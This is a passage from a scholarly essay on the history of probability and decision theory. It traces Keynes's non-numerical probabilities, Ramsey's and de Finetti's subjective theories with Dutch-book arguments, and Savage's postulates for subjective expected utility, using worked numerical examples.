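The concession is limited, because people who follow a convention resemble Bentham's calculators only while the convention lasts. If they really acted on numerical probabilities, their valuations would change only when they learned something new. Keynes expected conventional valuations to collapse suddenly because their foundations were so weak. In 1936 he had noted that the share prices of American ice companies were said to be higher in summer, although everyone knows that summer ends.

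Keynes used the same fears to explain why people hold money. Money in a drawer earns nothing, while bonds pay interest, so he asked why anyone "outside a lunatic asylum" would store wealth as money. He answered that holding money calms people who distrust their own forecasts. When that distrust grows, more of them want money but the supply hardly changes, so the interest rate rises until enough of them are willing to lend.

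Some invented figures show what this does to investment. An office building costs £240,000 to put up and should earn £10,000 a year indefinitely. At an interest rate of 4% it is worth

£10,000 / 0.04 = £250,000,

so it pays to build. If fear pushes the rate up to 5%, the building is worth only £200,000, and the project stops. The same fear may also cut the expected earnings to £8,000, which brings the value down to £160,000. Keynes saw no reason why the two effects should cancel out, and thought that they usually made each other worse. The builders then lose their jobs.

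In a 1938 letter to Hugh Townshend, which Zappia quotes, Keynes linked probability to the extra return people demand for taking risks, and the weight of argument to what they will give up for the comfort of holding money. An investor might think a fall in bond prices improbable and still keep his money in the bank because he has so little evidence either way. This plausibly explains some hoarding, but hoarding does not prove it, because an investor with an exact probability for every bond price would also keep some cash if he disliked risk enough.

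### Whether Keynes denied all measurement

Post Keynesian economists, who put uncertainty at the centre of Keynes's work, have commonly read the 1937 article to mean that much of the future has no probability of any kind. Shackle and Davidson built theories on this idea. The wording gives this reading some support, since "We simply do not know" is an odd thing to write about something one can estimate roughly. *The General Theory* also discusses conventions and confidence much more than probability.

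Brady (2019), in *What Keynes Stated in 1937, As He Had Stated in 1921*, calls this reading a "total fabrication". In his view, the article repeats Keynes's position in both books that nobody can forecast the distant future, but that people can make rational decisions about nearer events on quite limited evidence. He points out that Keynes never mentioned the article again and, in his letters, referred Townshend only to the books.

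Several of Keynes's examples concern the distant future, such as the price of copper in twenty years. But he put no date on the European war, which broke out two and a half years later. In *The General Theory* he had written that even five years was often too far ahead to estimate the earnings of a mine or a factory. Keynes's later silence about the article is also weak evidence of what he meant in it. Brady is right that many readers ignore the passage's limits, but distance in time does not fully explain those limits.

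Zappia suggests instead that by "calculable" Keynes may have meant only "numerical". The article would then rule out a single figure for the probability of war but still allow the non-numerical probabilities of 1921. The best evidence for this reading is in Keynes's letters to Townshend. Keynes had conceded some ground to Ramsey in 1931, but in 1938 he still wrote that on his theory "the probabilities themselves, quite apart from their weight or value, are not numerical". He is unlikely to have written this if he had come to believe that such cases had no probabilities at all.

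Keynes's own rules also show that a person can know something about an event that has no numerical probability. In February 1937 a European war before 1970 was at least as probable as one before 1940, because any war before 1940 would also be a war before 1970. Each new threat or mobilisation made war more probable than it had been the week before. Both comparisons can be made without numbers, and it would be strange to read Keynes as denying them. But they are little help to an investor deciding whether war is likely enough to justify opening a copper mine. According to Zappia, Keynes was still looking in 1938 for a rule for choosing in such cases.

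## Ramsey on measuring belief by action

Frank Ramsey published his first criticism of Keynes as a second-year undergraduate at Cambridge. In *Mr Keynes on Probability*, a review of the *Treatise*, Ramsey (1922) argued that Keynes had exaggerated the difficulty of giving a number to the logical relation between evidence and conclusion. He did not openly deny that this relation exists, although Gerrard (2023), in *Ramsey and Keynes revisited*, reports that he already denied it in his notes.

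Ramsey thought there was no probability to measure in some of Keynes's hard cases. "My carpet is blue" has no connection with "Napoleon was a great general", so neither gives the other any probability. In other cases, he thought the probability has a number but people lack the logical insight to find it. He compared Keynes to a surveyor who worries about errors in his measurements and decides that heights exist only relative to his instruments. When the surveyor comes to a mountain hidden in mist, he gives it a "non-numerical height" because he can't see whether it is taller than the others.

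The comparison assumes what Ramsey needed to prove. We know that a hidden mountain has a height in feet because we know how to measure mountains, even if mist prevents us from measuring this one. Keynes's man setting out for his walk can see both the high barometer and the black clouds. If no procedure would turn that evidence into a number, his problem is different from the surveyor's.

Ramsey had a stronger objection to the principle of indifference, which Keynes had restricted to avoid contradictions like the one about the factory's cubes. Suppose a substance's density is between 1 and 3. Keynes's restricted rule still makes the density equally likely to be above or below 2. But the volume of a unit of mass is between 1/3 and 1, and the rule makes that volume equally likely to be above or below 2/3, which corresponds to a density of 1.5. Both results can hold only if the density has no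 chance of being between 1.5 and 2.

Keynes took the review seriously. In a letter to the philosopher C. D. Broad that month, which Gerrard quotes, he admitted that Ramsey and other young men in Cambridge could raise "some very damaging criticisms", but felt confident that they were wrong.

### Relations that Ramsey could not perceive

Ramsey (1926), in *Truth and Probability*, rejected the logical relations. "I do not perceive them," he wrote, and he suspected that others did not either, because they so seldom agreed about which relation holds between two given propositions. Everyone seemed to know the general laws of probability but hardly any particular cases, as if they knew all of geometry but could not tell whether an object was round or square.

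People agree that a coin has an even chance of landing heads, but their evidence is complicated and nobody can state it exactly. The relation between two propositions should be easiest to see when they are simple, such as "this is red" and "that is blue", yet nobody claims to know what it is in such cases. Ramsey said that when he had to estimate a probability, he imagined knowing only the evidence and guessed how confident he would then be. He might correct the guess by asking what a wiser man would think, but he was still considering how strongly someone would believe something.

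These objections do more damage to Keynes's claim that people perceive the relations than to his claim that the relations exist. Mathematicians also disagree about difficult proofs, and nobody concludes that the proofs are neither valid nor invalid. But mathematicians can usually settle their disagreements by checking the steps, and Keynes had no comparable check for someone who looked at the evidence and saw no relation.

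Ramsey also argued against Keynes's view that some probabilities cannot be compared with any number. Suppose someone has seen a billion round things and all of them were red. Anyone who believes in learning from experience must admit that the probability of the next round thing being red can be compared with numbers. If a single instance gives no such probability, Ramsey asked, does it suddenly appear after, say, 233? A follower of Keynes could answer that comparisons become possible gradually. A few instances might make the probability clearly greater than one in a thousand, while many more might be needed to make it clearly greater than one half.

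### Belief as readiness to act

Ramsey gave up on Keynes's probability relations and tried to measure belief. He proposed that the strength of a belief is the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it. He rejected the view that it is a feeling of conviction, because people have almost no feeling about the things they take for granted. According to Gerrard, the idea of tying belief to action owed much to the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, whose papers Ramsey read in the winter of 1923–24.

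The belief need not lead to any action. Arsenic is poisonous even if nobody eats it, and a man who hardly ever thinks about the shape of the earth would still rely on its being round if he had to plan a voyage. Ramsey also didn't think he had to explain what goes on in the mind, since physicists had measured an electric current by how far it moved a magnetic needle when they could only guess what the current was.

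Ramsey thought the old method of measuring belief by offering a person bets was fundamentally sound but inexact. People may love or hate betting, and the offer itself may change their opinion. Money is also an imperfect unit. Small stakes would reduce that problem, but then people might not bother to think about the bet. He therefore looked for a method that would apply to any choice.

His example was a traveller at a crossroads who thinks that one of two roads is probably right. The traveller sets off along it and then sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. The surer he is of his road, the less far he will walk to check. Let *p* be his degree of belief that he is on the right road, *r* the value to him of reaching the right place, *w* the value of reaching the wrong one, and *f(x)* the nuisance of walking *x* yards to ask. If he does not ask, he can expect

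*pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*.

If he asks, he is certain to reach the right place, but he has the nuisance of the walk, so he gets *r* − *f(x)*. At the greatest distance *d* that he would be willing to walk, the two amounts are equal, and so

*p* = 1 − *f(d)* / (*r* − *w*).

Suppose the right place is worth 100 units to him, the wrong one is worth nothing, and every ten yards of walking is a loss of one unit to him. If he would walk at most 250 yards, his degree of belief is 1 − 25/100 = 0.75. If he would walk at most 400 yards, it is 0.6.

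The calculation requires knowing the traveller's values. A lazier man, who loses two units for every ten yards he walks, might also stop at 250 yards. His degree of belief would then be 1 − 50/100 = 0.5. Ramsey's greatest difficulty was working out both what a person wants and what he believes from his choices alone.

### From choices to numbers

Ramsey began with a belief whose strength he could identify without any units. He took a proposition that the person does not care about in itself, such as that a tossed coin will land heads. He called it ethically neutral, meaning that the person values two possible worlds equally if they differ only in whether the proposition is true.

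Suppose the person would rather spend a week in Venice than in Leeds. He is offered a choice between Venice if the coin lands heads and Leeds if it lands tails, or the reverse. If he thought heads more likely, he would want Venice on heads. If he doesn't mind which offer he gets, he believes in heads to degree one half. The proposition has to be neutral because a man who cared whether it was true, say one about his brother's health, might pick an offer for reasons other than likelihood.

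The coin can now measure how much he values things. If he is indifferent between a week in York and a toss of the coin for Venice or Leeds, York lies halfway between them. With Leeds at 0 and Venice at 100, York is 50. Anything he likes exactly as much as a toss between York and Venice is 75, and further tosses divide the scale as finely as anyone wants. In general, the difference in value between α and β equals the difference between γ and δ if he is indifferent between

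- α on heads and δ on tails, and
- β on heads and γ on tails,

because ½α + ½δ = ½β + ½γ is the same equation as α − β = γ − δ. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer.

With this scale Ramsey could measure belief in any proposition, including one the person cares about. Suppose someone is indifferent between having α for certain and having β if the proposition is true but γ if it is false. Ramsey defined his degree of belief in it as

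(α − γ) / (β − γ).

Take Keynes's man again. Suppose that a dry walk is worth 90 to him, a wet walk 10, and an afternoon at home 70 whatever the weather. If he is indifferent between going out and staying in, his degree of belief that it will stay dry is

(70 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.75.

Swapping the two walks gives his degree of belief in rain, (70 − 90)/(10 − 90) = 0.25. The figures add up to 1, as the rules of probability require, and would do so whatever values he gave the three afternoons. Ramsey derived the other basic rules from similar definitions and axioms about consistent preference. One axiom is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C.

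Keynes's man might not have a single point of indifference, though. He might certainly go out if the afternoon at home were worth 40, stay in if it were worth 80, and have no settled preference in between. His choices would then show only that his degree of belief in dry weather lies between 37.5% and 87.5%. Ramsey came nearest to ruling this out when he said that he could see no sharp division between beliefs that have a place on a numerical scale and beliefs that do not. That is a fair objection to sorting beliefs into two kinds, but it is not an objection to the idea that some beliefs cover a wider range than others.

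Ramsey also recognised that measuring belief is different from measuring evidence. He imagined that a psychogalvanometer, which detects emotion from electrical changes in the skin, could show how strongly people believed things. He wrote that Keynes would hardly have to accept that it had also measured the logical relations. The same is true of measuring belief by people's choices. Even if the man on his walk has a belief of exactly 0.75, someone who thinks that evidence objectively supports conclusions can still ask whether it supports that figure.

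### The Dutch book

Ramsey could judge whether a person's degrees of belief were consistent with one another. If they were not, he wrote, a cunning opponent could make bets with the person that would lose him money whatever happened. Such a set of bets, each acceptable to the person at his own odds, is now called a Dutch book.

Suppose that in 1937 someone gives a probability of 30% to a European war breaking out in 1938 and 20% to its breaking out in 1939, but 60% to its breaking out in either year. He will therefore buy or sell tickets that pay £100 if these events happen for £30, £20 and £60 respectively. A bookmaker sells him the either-year ticket for £60, and buys the 1938 ticket from him for £30 and the 1939 ticket for £20.

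| | War in 1938 | War in 1939 | No war in either year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices received minus price paid | −£10 | −£10 | −£10 |
| Payment on the ticket he bought | +£100 | +£100 | £0 |
| Payment on the tickets he sold | −£100 | −£100 | £0 |
| Total | −£10 | −£10 | −£10 |

If he had priced the ticket on either year at £40, the bookmaker could have reversed all three trades and still won £10. Only a price of £50 protects him.

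The loss is a symptom of inconsistent valuations, which the man would still have if he never met such a bookmaker, as most people never do, or if he refused to trade. A ticket on either year pays exactly what the two separate tickets pay together, but he values it at £60 under one description and £50 under the other. Ramsey thought it absurd for a person's choice to depend on how the options were presented.

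The argument does little to determine which numbers a person should have, since a man who gives 1% to each year and 2% to the pair is just as safe from the bookmaker. It also assumes that a person has one price for each ticket, at which he will both buy and sell, and that he will accept all the trades together. The statistician Cedric Smith showed in 1961 that someone with separate buying and selling prices can also avoid a sure loss.

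Ramsey accepted that his theory rested on betting but denied that this made it artificial. "All our lives we are in a sense betting," he wrote, and a person who goes to the station is betting that the train will run. This is a good reply to the objection that sensible people do not bet. But going to the station shows only that a person thinks the train likely enough to be worth the trip, not the exact odds at which he would bet on it.

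Ramsey used conditional bets to extend consistency to learning. Suppose a man gives 25% to hearing thunder this afternoon and 20% to hearing thunder and then getting rain. On a bet about rain that is cancelled unless it thunders, his odds should correspond to

0.20 / 0.25 = 80%.

If he then hears thunder and revises his beliefs consistently, his degree of belief in rain becomes 80%. Ramsey noted that this might not happen, because new knowledge can, for psychological reasons, upset a person's whole system of beliefs.

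### What Ramsey did not claim

Ramsey did not think that beliefs had exact values. He compared a degree of belief to the time between two events, which Einstein had shown to depend on how one measures it. Different ways of measuring a belief usually agree well enough, but Ramsey said that some beliefs seem less measurable because the methods disagree more about them. This brings him closer to Knight and Keynes than his reputation suggests. He left the mathematics of his theory unfinished because he thought completing it would be like working out to seven decimal places a result that was valid only to two. He called the psychology behind the theory false, but thought it useful in the way that Newton's mechanics is.

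Ramsey was equally clear that consistent beliefs can be wrong. People want their beliefs to agree with the facts as well as with each other, and he doubted whether consistency was always an advantage, since "it may well be better to be sometimes right than never right". In mathematics, for example, a theorem has a probability of 1 under formal logic even before anyone proves it, but a mathematician with only some promising evidence for it may reasonably be less than certain.

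Ramsey wanted a "human logic" for deciding what it is reasonable to believe, and he proposed to judge mental habits by whether they work. Suppose a man habitually expects rain when he sees black clouds. If rain follows seven times out of ten, the habit works best when his degree of belief in rain is about 70%. Gerrard describes a 1928 note in which Ramsey considered defining a reasonable degree of belief as this kind of proportion, but found that the definition failed when there were very few instances.

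The prospect of a European war in 1937 was such a case, so Ramsey's method could give Keynes a number for it but no reason to trust that number. In 1929 Ramsey criticised the essay for treating partial belief as something for psychologists to define and measure. He was planning to turn the essay into a book when he died in January 1930, aged 26.

### De Finetti's version

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed a similar theory around 1930 without knowing of Ramsey's work. He defined a person's probability for an event as the price that person would give, as in the traditional bet, for a ticket that pays out a fixed unit sum if the event happens. He preferred to keep the stakes small rather than construct a theory of value as Ramsey had.

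He called a person's prices coherent if no opponent could use them to guarantee a profit, and he proved that prices are coherent if and only if they obey the rules of probability. He also held that probability exists only in people's minds. In his view, every event is unique, including each throw of a die, and people group events because they judge them similar.

This seems to leave no place for an insurer's records, but de Finetti showed how they could shape opinion. Suppose two insurers both think that the order in which houses burn is irrelevant, so that only the number of fires matters. One starts by expecting half of all houses to burn, and holds this opinion as lightly as if he had seen one fire in two houses. The other expects a tenth to burn, as if he had seen one fire in ten. They then study the same 1,000 houses, of which 20 burned. Their new probabilities for the next house are

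(1 + 20) / (2 + 1,000) ≈ 2.1% and (1 + 20) / (10 + 1,000) ≈ 2.1%.

They have come to agree, though neither assumes that the house has a true probability. Their agreement depends on hundreds of cases that both regard as alike, which nobody had for wars.

De Finetti had worked as an actuary for 15 years, and he knew that insurers do not always agree. *De Finetti on Uncertainty*, a study of his Italian writings, draws attention to a 1967 textbook in which he reinterpreted Knight's distinction. He suggested that Knight's risks are cases in which people's probabilities differ only slightly, and that this near agreement makes them insurable. Where opinions differ widely, a market may fail to develop even though everyone has a definite probability. For example, the probabilities held by Knight's manufacturer and his rival implied fair premiums of £20,000 and £40,000 for the same policy.

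De Finetti thought that disagreement was a matter of degree, so he rejected Knight's sharp distinction and declined to use Knight's terms. But de Finetti's interpretation explains why an insurer might treat a house fire and a factory extension differently without claiming that either has an objective probability.

He had been similarly generous to Keynes in 1938. He gave the example of a slightly oblong die with two square faces and four oblong ones. Everyone can agree that the oblong faces are equally likely, and that each is more likely than a square face. If *a* is the probability of each oblong face and *b* that of each square one, then

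4*a* + 2*b* = 1, with *b* less than *a*,

so *a* must lie between 1/6 and 1/4. Nothing that everyone accepts settles where in that range it lies, and each person will choose his own figure. De Finetti allowed that someone who considered only what people have in common might reasonably describe this, as Keynes did, as an absence of comparability.

*De Finetti on Uncertainty* also describes an exchange with Savage, published in 1962, in which Savage said he found it hard to insist on precise figures for probabilities such as that of a war in the near future. De Finetti replied that he claimed only an adequate approximation, and that if this was not good enough, no other method would be. He never adopted interval probabilities, because he thought it even harder to give exact limits to one's vagueness than to give a single number. His concessions were mostly about differences between people or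 incomplete knowledge of someone's opinion, and he continued to hold that a coherent person's own opinion has a number.

### Keynes's reply

Keynes had begun to doubt the *Treatise* before Ramsey wrote his essay. In May 1926 he wrote to the book's German translator, F. M. Urban, that much of it was unsatisfactory and that the final theory of the subject might be very different from his own. He thought progress would have to start with what he called vague knowledge.

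The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite published Ramsey's papers in 1931. Keynes reviewed them, and reprinted the review in *Essays in Biography* in 1933. He accepted that the rules of probability only make a person's degrees of belief consistent with each other. He also accepted that the beliefs people start from are part of their human equipment, perhaps produced by natural selection, and more like perception and memory than formal logic. He wrote, "So far I yield to Ramsey – I think he is right."

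Keynes wrote, however, that in trying to separate rational degrees of belief from belief in general, Ramsey "was not yet, I think, quite successful". He thought that calling induction a useful mental habit was "not getting to the bottom" of it. Ramsey had never claimed to have finished this part of his work, and Keynes thought human logic might be the next field for philosophers to study.

Gerrard points out that Keynes did not mention Ramsey's method of measuring belief by bets, and takes this as a sign that Keynes still believed in non-numerical probabilities. Silence in a short review is not strong evidence, and Keynes's letters with Hugh Townshend seven years later are more useful. Brady relates that on 25 November 1938 Townshend asked how the role of confidence in explaining interest rates was connected with the weight of evidence in Keynes's theory of probability. Keynes replied on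 7 December, in the letter that linked weight to the comfort of holding money. He used the concepts of the *Treatise* without disowning them, and still described its probabilities as not numerical.

Scholars interpret these texts very differently. According to Gerrard's survey, Bradley Bateman believes Keynes adopted a subjective theory of probability, while Anna Carabelli regards Keynes's praise of Ramsey as lip service. Rod O'Donnell thinks Keynes conceded only that Ramsey's results followed from Ramsey's axioms. Runde and John Davis hold that Keynes gave up the logical relations but kept probabilities without numerical values. *Boole, Ramsey and the Keynes-Townshend exchanges on subjective probability* argues that Keynes accepted betting odds only when the evidence is complete. Gerrard thinks Ramsey influenced Keynes's general philosophy more than his theory of probability, by turning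 Keynes's attention to vague knowledge and reasonable habits.

O'Donnell's interpretation is hard to accept, because Keynes's concession was partly a claim about where people's beliefs come from, which does not follow from any axiom about preferences. Bateman's is hard to reconcile with Keynes's 1938 letter to Townshend, unless Keynes was merely explaining what he had once believed. Runde and Davis's account fits both texts best. Keynes could consistently agree with Ramsey that probability is about degrees of belief but deny that every degree has a number, because Ramsey had assumed, without proving it, that a reasonable person always has a single point of indifference.

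## Savage's proof that consistent choice implies probabilities

Ramsey left the mathematics of his theory unfinished. Nearly thirty years later, the statistician Leonard Savage published a complete version in *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954). He listed seven postulates about choice and proved that anyone who satisfies them chooses as if he gave every event a numerical probability and every outcome a numerical value, and weighted the values by the probabilities. Economists call this theory subjective expected utility. The proof is sound, so anyone who thinks a reasonable person can do without numbers has to reject at least one postulate.

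Savage, like Keynes, wanted to extend logic to uncertain matters. Keynes had asked how far one proposition supports another. Savage began with decisions instead, because he thought that people ultimately want a way to choose between courses of action and that measuring partial support was "at best a roundabout method of attack".

### States, acts and consequences

Savage's first example was an omelette. A man's wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and he offers to finish the cooking. A sixth egg may be rotten, and he must either use it or waste it. He can break it into the bowl with the others, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The invented numbers in brackets show how much he values each result.

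| | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette (100) | No omelette, five good eggs wasted (0) |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash (96) | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash (76) |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, good egg wasted (80) | Five-egg omelette (80) |

The columns are what Savage called states of the world. A state describes everything relevant that the person is uncertain about. An event is a set of states. If the man had a dozen doubtful eggs, there would be 2¹² = 4,096 states, and the event that exactly one egg is rotten would contain 12 of them. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person. An act assigns a consequence to each state, as each row of the table does.

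The man may not know whether one rotten egg would spoil the whole omelette. Savage dealt with this by adding states to make four, since the egg is either good or rotten and a rotten egg either would or would not spoil the rest.

### The postulates

The first postulate requires preferences to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that, given any two acts, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if he likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, he likes A at least as much as C. Savage defended transitivity by introspection. When he noticed that he preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, he felt as uncomfortable as when he caught himself in a logical contradiction, and he found it easy to reverse one of the preferences.

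Savage offered less argument for completeness. He admitted the temptation to let some pairs of acts be incomparable, since people sometimes feel undecided without feeling indifferent. But he guessed that such a theory would be "a blind alley losing much in power and advancing little" in realism. That is a prediction about which theory would be more useful, and it gives Keynes's man on his walk no reason to have a preference.

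Savage suggested testing for indifference with a small bonus. If a man is indifferent between walking and staying at home, offering him a shilling to stay at home should make him prefer to stay. If he is still undecided after the offer, he was not indifferent before it. Savage recognised that the test was imperfect, because the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus.

The second postulate expresses what Savage called the sure-thing principle. A businessman considering whether to buy a property thinks the next presidential election matters to its value. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would. He should therefore buy without waiting for the result. Savage knew of no other principle of decision outside logic that people accept so readily, except perhaps that preferences should form an order.

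To make this precise, Savage needed a version that mentioned only choices and said nothing about what a person would do if he knew something. The result is that outcomes two options share should not affect the choice between them. Consider four tickets on the 1912 election:

| | Wilson wins | Taft wins | Roosevelt wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 | £0 | £100 | £0 |
| Ticket 2 | £0 | £0 | £100 |
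| Ticket 3 | £100 | £100 | £0 |
| Ticket 4 | £100 | £0 | £100 |

Tickets 1 and 2 pay the same if Wilson wins, and so do tickets 3 and 4. The choice within each pair therefore matters only if Wilson loses, and in that case ticket 3 pays the same as ticket 1 and ticket 4 pays the same as ticket 2. Someone who prefers ticket 1 to ticket 2 must then prefer ticket 3 to ticket 4. This rule seems hard to deny, although Ellsberg later found that thoughtful people break it.

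The third postulate requires that how much a person likes a consequence does not depend on which state occurs. Someone going on a picnic may prefer a bathing suit to a tennis racket, but not if he learns that the picnic will be nowhere near water. Savage answered that this does not violate the postulate, because owning a bathing suit is not a consequence in his sense. Consequences are experiences, such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a hot beach with a new racket while everyone else swims. The mathematician Robert Aumann later questioned the postulate in letters to Savage.

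The fourth postulate is that the size of a prize should not affect which event a person prefers to bet on. The fifth is only that he prefers at least one consequence to another, because if he were indifferent between them all, his choices would reveal nothing about his beliefs.

The sixth postulate is that the world can always be divided into events so improbable that changing what happens in any one of them does not reverse a definite preference. Suppose a man prefers £10 to £5. He must still prefer the £10 if taking it means he will die should a coin produce one particular sequence of heads and tails, provided the sequence is long enough. This rules out treating death as infinitely bad. Savage thought nobody really does that, or at least nobody "who would cross the street to greet a friend". The seventh, a technical postulate, extends the theory to acts with infinitely many possible consequences.

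### How a number emerges

Savage defined "more probable" by a choice between bets. In his example, a man takes two eggs from his icebox, one brown and one white, and someone offers him a dollar if the egg he picks is good. He will get two fresh eggs in exchange either way, so he has no other reason to care which one is good. If he picks the brown egg, he considers it more likely to be good than the white one.

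This ranks events but does not yet give them numbers. To get numbers, he can compare the events with coin tosses. Suppose he considers all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails in ten tosses equally probable. The event to measure is that the next president will be a Democrat, and the prize is $100.

He is first asked to choose between winning if a Democrat is elected and winning if the first toss lands heads, which covers 512 of the sequences. He chooses the coin, so his probability for a Democrat is below one half. Next he compares the Democrat with a set of 256 sequences, and this time he chooses the Democrat, so his probability is above one quarter. Each question halves the range. After ten questions, he might prefer the Democrat to a set of 430 sequences but prefer a set of 431 sequences to the Democrat. His probability then lies between

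430/1,024 ≈ 41.99% and 431/1,024 ≈ 42.09%,

a range of about a thousandth. Ten more tosses would narrow it to about a millionth, and in principle only one number fits all his answers.

Savage's own postulate holds if a person can choose a coin and a number of tosses that make each sequence sufficiently improbable, even if he does not think the coin fair. Savage found this easier to accept than de Finetti's outright assumption that the world can be divided into as many equally probable events as anyone likes.

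The sure-thing principle makes the numbers add up as probabilities should. If he considers a Democratic win as probable as 430 of the sequences, and a Republican win as probable as 500 others, he must consider a win for either party as probable as the 930 sequences together. Otherwise, replacing part of a bet with something equally probable would change how much he liked the bet.

Once Savage has probabilities, he can use them to measure values. The cook's five-egg omelette is worth 80 on a scale from 0 to 100 if he likes it exactly as much as an 80% chance of a six-egg omelette and a 20% chance of none. Ramsey had worked in the opposite order, using a single coin to measure values and then the values to measure beliefs.

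Savage's theorem is that anyone who satisfies the postulates prefers one act to another exactly when its expected value is higher. Only one set of probabilities fits his preferences, while the zero and the unit of his values are arbitrary. If the cook's probability that the egg is good is 90%, the expected values are

- bowl: (0.9 × 100) + (0.1 × 0) = 90,
- saucer: (0.9 × 96) + (0.1 × 76) = 94,
- throwing the egg away: 80.

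The cook uses the saucer, and he doesn't need arithmetic to choose it. But the saucer is the best choice at any probability between 20% and 95%, so someone watching him would learn very little about his beliefs. To find the exact probability, Savage needed the cook's preferences between all conceivable acts, including some that no cook can perform, such as one that produces a six-egg omelette only if the egg is rotten. Completeness is a much stronger assumption than it sounds, because it covers options the person will never face and may never have thought about.

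### Consistent numbers and accurate numbers

Another man could answer the same questions and end up with a probability of 90% for a Democrat. If his choices satisfy the postulates, the theorem applies to him too, as it does to the man with 42%. It does not imply that either number is accurate or supported by the evidence. Savage accepted that two reasonable people with the same evidence may disagree. He suspected that taste is not the only element in decisions about which "there is no disputing".

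Of the four things people mean when they call an uncertainty unmeasurable, Savage's theorem contradicts only the claim that a rational person need not act on a numerical probability. Knight's manufacturer may well have a probability, in Savage's sense, that his extension will succeed, but the insurer still has no reason to trust it.

Savage thought that the main use of his postulates was "to police my own decisions for consistency", but they can reveal an inconsistency without showing how to resolve it. Suppose a man considers all 32 possible results of five coin tosses equally probable, but also thinks that getting four or five heads is more probable than getting heads on both of the first two tosses. These opinions conflict, because six of the 32 results have four or five heads and eight begin with two heads. Most people would give up the second opinion, because they feel surer of the first.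 Savage pointed out that nothing in his theory requires this, or explains what being surer means.

### Savage's own reservations

Savage's postulates implied that he could determine his probability that the next president would be a Democrat to any number of decimal places, but he wrote that he could obviously do so only roughly. He did not think this was excused by the fact that physicists' theories are not quite exact either. Their theories make predictions, which can be nearly right, but his was a standard for the person using it, and it was unclear what it would mean for such a standard to be nearly right.

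One possible remedy is to give probabilities to probabilities. Someone might think it equally likely that the right figure for a Democrat is 30% or 50%. But Savage reported the statistician Max Woodbury's objection that the two figures combine into a single exact one, 40%, much as the two estimates of Knight's manufacturer did. The person could also be unsure how likely each figure is to be right, and so on without end. In a footnote to the 1972 edition, Savage mentioned another "tempting" way to represent unsure opinions, by replacing the single set of probabilities with many.

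Savage expected Keynes and the mathematician Bernard Koopman to object to the sixth postulate. It implies that a more probable event always has a larger numerical probability, which Koopman denied. If a marksman fires at a wall with an infinitely thin line drawn on it, the probability that a given point on the bullet will hit the line is zero. Koopman held that this event is still more probable than an impossible one, such as the bullet landing nowhere. Savage replied that he saw no reason to think anyone would rather stake a prize on hitting the line than on an impossible event. If the line were a real band of paint and the point a real dot, the probability would be above zero and the problem would disappear.

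That is a reasonable answer to Koopman, but it does not address Keynes's main disagreement with Savage. Keynes held that some probabilities cannot be ranked against each other at all, which conflicts with completeness. *Uncertainty goes mainstream* cites Savage's comment on the sixth postulate as evidence that he understood this part of Keynes well. But the comment is about infinitely small differences, and Savage did not mention Keynes when he dismissed incomparable options as a blind alley.

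Savage also doubted that anyone could apply his theory to very large problems. In principle, a person makes a single decision in his life, choosing a plan that covers everything that might happen. Savage called this the "Look before you leap" principle, and thought that following it to the letter would be "utterly ridiculous" because nobody could do it. People cannot even plan a picnic or a game of chess that way. They have to confine themselves to what he called small worlds, simplified situations whose possible states and acts they can lay out in advance. He could give no general rules for choosing a small world, and thought it a matter of judgement and experience.

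Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, writes that Savage called it "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside a small world, and complains that Savage's modern followers apply it everywhere. In his book, Savage used the phrase to describe planning a whole life in advance. Binmore is still right that the theory is limited to small worlds, because Savage saw no practical way to use it outside them.

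Even a small world can mislead. Savage imagined a man called Jones who is choosing between a sedan, a convertible and a thousand dollars. Jones may think of the convertible as a definite outcome, but its value depends on whether he gets a long holiday somewhere warm. Some invented figures show how this can distort a probability. Suppose that Jones, taking everything into account, thinks he has an even chance of the holiday, and that a convertible is worth 300 to him with the holiday and 100 without it. If he can win a convertible by betting on the holiday, the bet is worth

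1/2 × 300 = 150.

If he bets instead on an unrelated event with probability *q*, the bet is worth

*q* × (1/2 × 300 + 1/2 × 100) = 200*q*.

The two bets are equally good when *q* is 0.75, so he bets as if the holiday had a probability of 75%. If a convertible is the only prize, his choices break none of the postulates. Savage had proved with an abstract example that such cases are possible. He felt there was little danger of being deceived by one, but he could not find a practical test for them and considered this "ground for caution".

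Having to lay everything out in advance is a more serious limitation for Keynes's examples. Someone opening a copper mine can list possible prices, strikes and wars, but he can include an invention nobody has thought of yet only under a heading such as "anything else". He would then have to say how much the mine would earn in that state, and he has no idea.

### How economists came to adopt the theory

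Savage began as a mathematician and had been an assistant to John von Neumann. In 1947 von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a proof that people with consistent preferences between lotteries with known probabilities act as if they were maximising expected utility. Early in 1949, while Savage was lecturing on game theory at the Cowles Commission, a mathematically minded group of economists in Chicago, it occurred to him that a similar approach might work for personal probabilities.

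*Uncertainty goes mainstream* quotes a 1961 letter to de Finetti in which Savage described what happened next. The group's director, Tjalling Koopmans, was so enthusiastic that he called a seminar on the idea for the following morning. Savage resented this because he wanted to develop the idea himself. Koopmans told him that he was notorious for neglecting his own good ideas, and made him promise to report on this one at a conference in Boulder, Colorado. Savage read de Finetti while preparing his talk. When he later read Ramsey, he realised Ramsey had been ahead of him "in the whole matter".

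Koopmans went on to promote the finished theory in a 1957 book on economic method, where he praised Savage for deriving "surprisingly strong and detailed conclusions from postulates that seem unobjectionable". He described the postulates as requiring only that preferences be consistent and sharp. Keynes would have disputed the requirement of sharpness, since a person can have consistent preferences without having a sharp one about everything.

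At a conference in Pittsburgh in 1955, Koopmans had already complained that Savage's theory was getting too little attention. The economist George Shackle had sent a paper based on his own theory, in which people judge how surprised they would be by an outcome rather than assign it a probability. The economist Albert Hart objected that without subjective probabilities, models would be so intractable that "analysis would be paralysed". The psychologist Ward Edwards sided with Shackle on one point. He had experimental evidence that the numbers people attach to events do not add up as probabilities must. But Savage's supporters could reply that his theory was about how people should behave, while this evidence was about how they do behave.

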